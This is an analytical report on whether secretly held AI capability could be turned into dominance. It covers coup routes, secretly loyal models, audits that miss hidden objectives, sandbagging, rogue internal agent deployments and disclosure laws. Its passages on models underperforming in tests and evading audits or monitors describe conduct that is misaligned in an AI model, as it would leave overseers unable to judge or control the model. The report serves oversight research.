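The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was not enough to dominate the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms because, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that America's friends could easily outvote his own. In February 1948 Moscow-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans and British flew in food and coal for almost a year.

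One reason was that the United States had only nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. None of the 50 was assembled, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had also survived losing a huge part of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so destroying a few of its cities might not have made it surrender.

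American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that the leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviets, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

Some people think the United States could have dominated the world if it had been ruthless enough. A member of Grace's reading group suggested that it might have bombed Soviet cities and kept replacing the bombs while its enemy was off balance. Another member thought this would only have sent Stalin's army across the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle the question, so the case is better evidence that a government may leave such an advantage unused than that the advantage was too small.

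Bostrom warns against expecting the same restraint from an AI. People seldom bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and officials worry about the law, public opinion and one another. An AI with a single goal might have none of these inhibitions. A small group of people would be somewhere in between. They would fear failure as much as anyone, but public opinion cannot restrain their use of a capability the public does not know about.

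Grace adds that even if the country could have used its bombs to take over the world, a small group inside it would have found this hard, because it would have needed aircrews, bomb assemblers and generals to cooperate. The bomb also would not have helped with governing afterwards, which involves tasks such as collecting taxes and policing streets.

### From capability to power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to obey, but AI systems trained to obey one person would not refuse. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots as skillfully as soldiers control their own bodies. No AI came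 close to this when the report appeared, and that level of robot control still looks distant.

The report predicts that exclusive access will arise in two ways. Fewer companies may stay at the frontier, because of rising costs, accelerating research or a government decision to merge the leading projects. Fewer people within each company may also have access to its best models. A company whose model can design weapons has good reason to restrict most employees' access as a precaution, but its chief executive may be able to demand unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, there may be no human researchers who need access. Forethought adds that a model loyal to the company's leaders could deliberately do badly in tests, so outsiders would underestimate its capabilities.

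The leaders would then need to turn access into power. They could do so through wealth, political influence, control of institutions or force, and each leaves different evidence.

A fortune becomes visible when its owner spends it. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company and might try to influence it must generally report the stake within five business days. Large investment managers publish their shareholdings 45 days after each quarter ends, so shares bought at the start of a quarter can go unreported for about four and a half months. Private companies disclose much less. Regulators, competitors and journalists would still notice someone buying a large part of the economy, though they might not know where the money came from.

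In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company uses AI to replace its staff, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build small drones and seizes power. Everyone knows that the company has become enormous, which is why the government acts, but they miss how quickly the factories can switch from civilian goods to weapons.

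Political influence is harder to see. American lobbyists file quarterly reports and election campaigns name many of their donors, but some nonprofit groups that pay for political advertising do not have to name theirs. Advice from a hidden model leaves no public record, so a president with exclusive access to it would look like a talented politician. Opponents would see the results in elections and new laws, perhaps years after the help began.

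Forethought is particularly worried about backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power. In its example, a head of state uses AI to win landslide victories, prosecute opponents selectively and stage a cyberattack that people blame on a foreign power. The leader then claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Newspapers would report most of these steps as they happened. Readers would know that the leader was gaining power, but not that the steps belonged to one plan or that an AI had helped design it.

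To control an institution through AI, someone has to get AI systems into it. A ministry that replaces its officials with AI has to sign contracts and dismiss people, which legislators, unions and courts can see months in advance. If the systems openly put one person's orders first, outsiders can object before the ministry starts using them. If they serve that person secretly, the contracts look normal, and the first clear sign may be the ministry's refusal to obey anybody else.

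Force is the most visible route to dominance today. Building a private army takes many people, weapons and a long time, and Forethought agrees that any government would notice and stop it. But Forethought worries that automated design and manufacturing could make the work much faster and eliminate the need for workers who might reveal it. It also considers whether someone could hack an army's robots. That would be a route to power only once armies relied heavily on machines that fight without human operators, which they did not by 2025.

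A successful coup may need little force. There were more than 200 between 1950 and 2010, and in some, only a few battalions acted while the rest of the army stood aside. Soldiers often stand aside because they believe the coup has already succeeded, so well-timed false messages can matter as much as weapons. The public usually finds out within hours, but by then the people who could have resisted may already have given up.

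### Secret loyalties and the search for them

Forethought's most worrying route to power combines exclusive access with secret loyalties. In this scenario, a chief executive orders obedient AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to later generations, including the ones that design military systems. When an army tests the systems it is buying, the important change will have been made years earlier inside a company. Forethought acknowledges that doing this to a prominent model undetected would have been very difficult in 2025, and that detection methods will also improve.

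Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors can find hidden objectives in AI models. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with such an objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its inner workings or training data, failed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the versions not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

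The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had created the behaviour. The best tool reached 87 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but helped little with models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. Tools for examining a model's inner workings did worse overall than the best prompting tools, partly because the investigator often failed to draw the right conclusion from their output.

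In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations and behave normally in all others. Auditors who could only query the models found nothing unless they knew whom the loyalty served, and even then their best method of questioning worked in only 17 percent of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did identify suspicious examples, but less accurately when they made up a smaller share of the data.

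The audits also produced false alarms. When auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared, the smallest model looked loyal in 70 percent of automated audits even without loyalty training, compared with 40 percent for the trained version. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for can apparently prompt a weak model into producing it, so a fair audit needs an untrained model for comparison.

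A clean audit should therefore lower an analyst's suspicion only somewhat. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a secret loyalty. If the audit detects 58 percent of such loyalties and has no false positives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. With a detection rate of 35.5 percent, it falls to 6.7 percent. If the audit cannot detect the loyalty, as was almost the case for Lamerton and Roger's outside auditors, the chance stays at 10 percent.

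All these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of 2026, and people had planted the behaviours using fairly simple methods. Stronger models might hide a loyalty better, but auditors would also have stronger AI to help them. The advantage of seeing the training data will probably outlast any particular detection rate, because auditors who have the data don't depend on getting the model to reveal itself. But a company's leaders control that data, and an audit is only as good as the records they hand over. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see the training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code.

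### What could still stop a holder

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest barrier to dominating other countries. A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared with Winter-Levy in the interview, named three ways of taking this capability away: destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, cutting the communications that control them, or building missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survive. AI might help with each, but Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that any leader would be confident enough of success to act.

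Submarines, for example, are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. An attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival had ten at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all ten would be only 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 90 percent, leaving a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker could not rehearse on the real target, and the defender could cheaply lower the attacker's odds with decoys and recorded submarine noise.

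Winter-Levy thinks rivals would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a large missile defence in time to respond, but might not notice if it became much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collected. If such a breakthrough came faster than other countries could adapt, they could be vulnerable for a while without knowing it.

This barrier protects states from each other, but it does much less to protect a country's own citizens from a takeover at home. A president cannot use nuclear submarines against a company that is gradually capturing the government, and whoever captured the government would also control the submarines. But the leader of a successful coup in Washington or Beijing would still face other nuclear powers.

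Physical production is another obstacle. Kokotajlo illustrated the value of a 30-year lead by imagining the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910, and gave it about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world. One reader objected that the economy of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel for its tanks. A similar problem applies to a hidden AI model. It can design a weapon in an afternoon, but somebody has to mine the materials, build the factory and fix the machines. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but the cost would fall only after mass production, which outsiders would see.

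The need for human cooperation also slows a holder down, but it is a less dependable safeguard, because people can cooperate without understanding what they are helping with. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by smallpox and a very large number of local allies, many of whom expected to end up better off. The allies could see the Spaniards but misjudged what the alliance would lead to. An AI company could likewise find many politicians and investors eager to work with it, each seeing only the benefit to themselves.

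Rival AI may be the best protection inside a country. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over if everybody had these capabilities, because the others could keep it in check. Competitors a few months behind could use their models to repair software, examine suspicious transactions or warn officials about a campaign of manipulation. They would not need to match the leader at everything, since defenders also start with the law, the police and the army on their side. This protection weakens if the lead grows, or if the rivals built their models with tools that the leader controls.

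### Conditions that decide when it shows

How early outsiders notice depends largely on whether the holder needs anything that someone already counts, such as shares, contracts, factories or soldiers. Noticing helps only if there is still time to respond. Suppose a holder can turn money into political control in six months, and its purchases become public after four and a half. Opponents then have six weeks to respond, far less than the two years Congress took to ban bulk phone collection after Snowden's leak.

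People can notice the effects of a hidden capability without discovering it if those effects have another plausible explanation. Germany, for example, blamed radar for U-boat losses that were partly due to Allied codebreaking. Similarly, a company that grows rich, wins contracts and gains friends in government looks like an ordinary successful company, and usually is one. The table lists the conditions under which each route to dominance would be noticed early, noticed too late, or noticed but misinterpreted.

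| Route | Visible early if | Visible too late if | Visible but misattributed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | The holder has to buy listed shares or raise money from investors who ask questions | The holder gains control before its next reports are due | The company sells popular products that could explain the profits |
| Political influence | The effort needs many paid people, or donors whom the law requires a campaign to name | Voters learn of the help after the winner has changed the rules | The politician already has a reputation for skill |
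| Control of institutions | Several suppliers' systems check one another, and independent auditors can read the training data | One supplier's systems already run the institution when their loyalty shows | Early signs look like software faults, or the orders come with a plausible legal justification |
| Force | The holder needs new factories, recruits or weapons | The holder can command or hack forces that already exist | The factories make civilian goods, or the weapons seem to be for a lawful government order |

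## What outsiders can see of unreleased AI models, and what rules add

Outsiders could more easily tell a company with a secret model from one with good products if they knew what each company's best model could do. They learned a lot about unreleased models during 2026, but nearly all of it came from the companies, their staff, or accidents.

Kokotajlo's 2025 guess of three to nine months, from the AI Futures Project, covers only the time until a developer announces a capability. Developers then usually announced a model at about the time they released it, so the same guess could serve for the whole gap between internal use and public release. But the time between announcement and release was already growing. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level on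 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The public knew about that model but would not be able to use it for months.

### Five disclosures in 2026

| What came out | How it came out | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability (March and April) | An accidental leak, then an announcement with restricted access | Exactly what Anthropic's staff were using it for |
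| 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model (October) | Publication by the company | How many of the unchecked results are right, and what the model can do in other fields |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased Claude (20 November) | Publication by an employee | Which version of Claude he used, and what else it can do |
| OpenAI's pre-training figures (22 November) | A voluntary report | Which abilities its newest models have |
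| Claims of far stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI (24 November) | Anonymous sources, through Axios | How much stronger, and at what |

The public first heard of Mythos in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since late February. On 7 April the company announced the model, published detailed test results, and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic tested the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, and staff reported becoming four times as productive on average. The announcement came about six weeks after internal use began. This is less than Kokotajlo's three months,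 although the abilities may have appeared earlier in training.

OpenAI was quicker to publicise its successes than its problems. In May it celebrated the mathematical ability of the unreleased model behind the GitHub incident. Judging by Transformer's dates, the incident had apparently already happened by then, but OpenAI did not mention it until July.

In September OpenAI said its AI had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The October manuscripts came from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known when the breakthrough happened. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for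 more than a year. After an upgrade, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a thread on the company's internal chat.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic hinted at its progress in August, when it said an unreleased Claude had improved a related result, according to AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, found the full proof late on Sunday 15 November. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing it, because the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. He released the proof on Friday, a day after the sale.

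The company's leaders therefore knew about a historic result several days before the public did, during the company's stock market debut. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge, in his statement, called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be false. Five days is a very short delay, but it shows that a company can have ordinary commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet about what its models have done.

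Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
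2. Dozens of people ran the code without errors and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the one in Mathlib. Without this check, a valid proof of some other statement could have passed for a proof of the famous one.
4. Several separately written programs checked the logic. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

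Anthropic staff later used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the shortened version and found no errors. Some early news stories repeated a figure of more than 250,000 pages for the written proof, which Alpöge had made up as a joke and later apologised for. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize.

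The checks leave almost no doubt that the proof is correct, but they do not show who did what. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances he had not yet mastered. He did not specify in his announcement which version of Claude it was, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. Later reporting established that it was an internal version.

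### OpenAI's pre-training figures

Two days after the proof came out, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that developers usually treat as trade secrets. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code after pre-training. The model reads a sample one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens

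L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems scored about 0.76.

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of L means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L). That is 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the mathematics model, so a fairly small improvement in prediction accompanied a huge change in what the models could do. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A capability can therefore be hidden from its own developer, although it gives nobody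 any power until someone finds it.

Log-perplexity on its own is a poor measure of the gap between internal and public models. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity does not measure. The same chart shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next internal model. Nobody can compare these figures with Anthropic's or Google's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no equivalent from other laboratories. Even if they published one, differences in training data and in how models divide text into tokens would complicate the comparison.

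### How large the gap was in December 2026

For the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI, the gap was probably at least a few months. Kokotajlo's range still looks reasonable if it means the time until the public can use an equivalent model. In the cases that outsiders can date, the time until the announcement was shorter, about six weeks for Mythos and less than a week for the Riemann proof. But a company chose to announce these cases or failed to keep them secret, so they can't show how long other capabilities have gone unannounced. Outsiders also have no good measure of the gap in ability.

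The gap might also stop closing if either company permanently kept its future frontier models internal, as some of its staff have debated. Mills reports that the company could still sell narrower products based on them, for example for science or enterprise work. But the public would never get the company's best models, and the people with access would keep their advantage as long as competitors stayed behind.

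The existence of stronger unreleased models is now a shallow secret. So is much of what they can do in mathematics and hacking, where outsiders can check a proof and victims can notice a break-in. The 2026 disclosures contain much less about persuasion, political strategy or trading. A chief executive's private use of an unrestricted model for any of these could still be a deep secret, even at a company that has disclosed a lot about its models' mathematical abilities.

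### What the laws require

Lawmakers have tried to get some of this information without relying on leaks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has signed a similar law, SB 315. In Europe, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act.

| Law | What it requires on internal use | Who sees the result | When |
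|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework, reports of serious incidents, and a detailed report on any model that counts as on the market | The EU's AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days; an updated model report when its abilities change materially |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal use, summaries of catastrophic risk, and incident reports | The public sees the framework; the Governor's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
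| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same, plus registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months; most incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety plan, and an audit of whether the company follows it | An outside auditor | Audits from January 2028 |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, written in January 2026, before the Illinois law, finds three weaknesses in such rules. First, a company may be able to argue that the rules do not cover its internal models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively".

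The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use, and the paper argues that a model built into such a system should count as being on the market. But recital 97, which the paper relies on, exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for its research assistant, and a regulator could answer that the assistant is used to build the next product. Somewhat inconsistently, the paper later assumes that regulators would mostly get only the general framework for internal models. No court has settled the matter, and a model that a company uses only in California may not be in service in the EU.

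The second problem the paper raises is timing. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February retraining it on its own code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new report under the company's own criteria. Quarterly reports are also slow. A model that enters internal use at a random point in the quarter would first appear in a report about six weeks later on average, and thirteen weeks later at worst. If AI research accelerated so much that time horizons doubled every month, they would grow eightfold between reports.

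Third, regulators may not know what to ask for. A bill introduced in the United States Senate in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would first have to know that the developer had something worth requesting, and it would have no reason to ask about a model kept inside the company. Officials will be able to use New York's register to see which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have.

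Reports can also be hard to use once they arrive. California's go to an office where one adviser reviews them, according to Transformer. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies opposed this and lawmakers dropped the provision. The state can seek penalties from a company that fails to report or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But truthfully reporting something alarming breaks no rule, and the law gives the governor no power to make the company stop.

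SB 53's definition of a catastrophe is a more basic limitation for someone worried about concentrated power. Broadly, the law covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An executive who used a hidden model to win elections or outmanoeuvre a board would not obviously create a risk of this kind. The threshold is high even for accidents. The legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold concluded that the Hugging Face attack apparently did not qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws.

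### What developers could be asked to disclose

In April 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposed a list of questions for developers to answer every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. It covers the abilities of internal models, what staff use them for, what safeguards are in place, and who has access. Because answering everything would be a burden, the paper picks out four questions to start with:

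- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for in its models, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of the changes to the company's training process does a human expert review, and how?

These are sensible priorities for preventing AI accidents. For detecting a small group with exclusive access, two questions left off the short list would be more useful: roughly how many employees can use the best models and how senior they are, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to those models.

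The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find the answers difficult to verify, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use their written reports against them. This is plausible for a company that expects to remain answerable. If the holder of a hidden capability does not expect to remain answerable, the argument has the same weakness as Swire's front-page test.

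IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* would require a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That would remove most of the quarterly delay. AI Futures Project would go much further by giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still uses internally. It also proposes that companies keep a public table of their best internal results once models reach certain scores. If companies complied, hiding a lead in ability would be very difficult, because thousands of people with no loyalty to the company could test the models themselves.

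### Protecting people who speak up

Much of this depends on insiders, who may be the only people who know that a report is false. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

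The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If twelve engineers and a chief executive ran a secret project, quite possibly none of them would qualify. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and having a secret model is not a crime. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist, as Mills's sources did.

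The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, so an employee there would also have to identify a rule the company had broken. All these laws work best for someone who already knows that what they have seen is dangerous and illegal. They would give little help to someone who has noticed only that a few colleagues have access to an unfamiliar model.

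### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could examine unreleased models themselves instead of waiting for a report. In the largest trial so far, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important from the published version, which gives readers some assurance that the missing passages would not change its conclusions.

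METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the evaluators also learned how the companies were using the models. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. No outsider could have reached this conclusion from public information. Separately, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

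In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, as is the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed at the White House that month.

Embedded evaluators would be hard to deceive about a model that a large part of the company was using, because they would see people working with it and could ask about it. They would be less help with a model known to only a few people, because they have to take the company's word for which models exist and which is best. Access to records of what each group of chips is doing would be a partial check, since a secret model also has to run on chips.

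### Understated test results

Even an evaluator with access to the right model may underestimate its capabilities if the model deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call "sandbagging". A model may sandbag because somebody trained it to, or on its own initiative, for instance because it has worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions. Pachocki expects this kind of problem to grow as models become more aware of when people are testing them.

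A developer can also understate a model's ability without falsifying anything. Suppose a model breaks into a certain computer system in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt would record a 10 percent success rate, but with ten independent attempts the model has a 65 percent chance of getting in at least once. The time, tools and instructions a model gets can matter as much. Outsiders can learn little from a published score unless the developer also says how hard it tried to get a good one.

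In 2024, to test how well auditors can find hidden ability, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. Training such a model on a few good answers was usually enough to restore its full ability, sometimes even in subjects the answers did not cover.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, was a harder test. One team prepared several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Questioning the models failed when they convincingly imitated a weaker model, and methods that examined their inner workings were more promising but inconsistent. Training again brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, even with a single correct example. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement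 did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

Auditors who want to know how dangerous a model is can accept that ambiguity, because they learn what the model can do either way. But they need permission to train the model, which is much more access than a customer gets, and they need examples of good answers. For tasks that no human can do well, there may be nobody who can supply such examples.

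Developers can know surprisingly little about their own models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work. If one in ten researchers at the company thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have a 19 percent chance of including none of them. When a board member asks what a model can do, staff may therefore give a wrong answer in good faith.

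### The costs of disclosure

Disclosing a capability can encourage rivals to pursue it. Figures showing that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research might lead competitors to do the same. Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse, but he now believes rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway. He is probably right, but disclosure could still encourage rivals to pursue capabilities they did not know were possible.

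Publicity might also attract thieves. Delaney and Acharya note that a state wanting to overtake the leading companies would have to steal their internal models, because stealing a released one would leave it months behind. But the people most likely to steal a model are the least likely to rely on public reports to learn that it exists, and keeping quiet about a model does not make it secure. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

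Most of the proposals try to limit these drawbacks by giving the public a general description of what internal models can do, and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the details under confidentiality rules. Nuclear regulators and drug agencies already handle commercial secrets this way. A statement that a company's internal model is much better at hacking than its public one would warn defenders without revealing how the company built the model.

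Disclosure rules can also backfire if a company looks less hard because it must publish what it finds, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges. Confidential reviews reduce this temptation, but the public must then rely on whoever reads them.

A period of restricted access can be useful. Delaney and Acharya suggest treating the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use a new model to repair software before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos. Outsiders knew the model existed and broadly what it could do, so they could prepare for it and argue about who should have access.

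### When the government is the holder

All these rules depend on a government watching a company. They work much less well if the government is using the hidden model itself, or if a few officials share it with the company's leaders. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state such as California cannot regulate a federal agency, and its emergency office could do little with a report about a project that the federal government had classified.

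AI Futures Project expects that the leaders of a secret AGI project would bring in the president. Officials would then have many uses for the model, from winning wars to countering foreign propaganda, and the company's security team might use it to identify employees who were leaking. The White House would hesitate to consult independent experts, because any of them might leak. Decisions about a very powerful technology could then rest with a few dozen people with a shared interest in secrecy.

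Federal employees who object can take classified information to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, but not to the public. The people who receive these complaints may be unable to act. The president can dismiss inspectors general, as Donald Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Legislators briefed on the NSA's secret programmes could not consult experts or tell their colleagues what they had heard.

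More government access to companies' internal models, which Delaney and Acharya recommend, therefore carries a risk that they do not discuss. It would help honest officials restrain a company, but a dishonest president could use it to find out which company had the most useful model. Sending reports to several bodies that do not answer to the same person would reduce this risk. SB 53 already allows some of this, since the state's Attorney General and emergency office can pass reports to the legislature and the governor as well as to the federal government. Congress could do something similar by giving the minority party's technical staff the same access as the majority's. Neither arrangement would reveal a project that the government had run from the start in its own data centres with its own staff. To learn of such a project, the public would still depend on leaks, foreign governments and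 whatever Congress could learn from the budget.

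## A worked assessment of three cases

Three hypothetical holders show how the five conditions combine. In the first case, a dozen people at a large AI company have an unreleased model and try to gain control of their own country within a year. In the second, a state hopes to dominate its rivals through a secret three-year AI project, with new data centres and 5,000 people who know its purpose. In the third, an intelligence agency has a hidden way into equipment that other governments buy. A hundred people know about this access, and the agency wants to use it for ten years to dominate those governments.

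The probabilities below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each assumes that someone makes the attempt and that the conditions in the rows above it hold. A dagger (†) marks a guess.

| Condition | Company group, 1 year | State project, 3 years | Agency, 10 years | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built without outsiders noticing | 70–95%† | 10–60%† | 40–90%† | Searches for data centres, Biopreparat, Crypto AG, Dual_EC_DRBG |
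| Insiders keep quiet | 85–99%† | 3–94% | 78–99.6% | Leak rates from Grimes and the Axios sources |
| Nobody else gets it | 10–50%† | 5–40%† | 23–90%† | Gaps between AI developers, atomic spies, rediscovery of zero-days |
| Used without revealing it | 20–70%† | 20–70%† | 60–95%† | Ultra, Crypto AG, the AI incidents of 2026 |
| Turned into dominance before anyone can respond | 0.1–10%† | 0.5–10%† | 0.01–1%† | The atomic monopoly, the six exposed programmes; no successful case |
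| First four together | 1–33% | 0.003–16% | 4–77% | |
| All five together | 0.001–3% | 0.00002–2% | 0.0004–0.8% | |
| All five, using midpoints | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.1% | |

The two ranges without a dagger come from Grimes's formula, using his lowest leak rate and his FBI rate. At the rate from the Axios sources, 5,000 people would have practically no chance of keeping the secret for three years. But people in a classified project probably behave more like government staff than like employees of an AI company. For the dozen people at the company, the formula gives at least a 97 percent chance of keeping the secret. The table's range is lower to allow for accidents and suspicious colleagues.

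The agency's 23 percent is the chance that one ordinary flaw stays undiscovered for ten years at the RAND rate of 0.145 a year. The 90 percent is a guess at the same chance for a secret-key back door, which outsiders cannot find just by searching.

### Which number matters most

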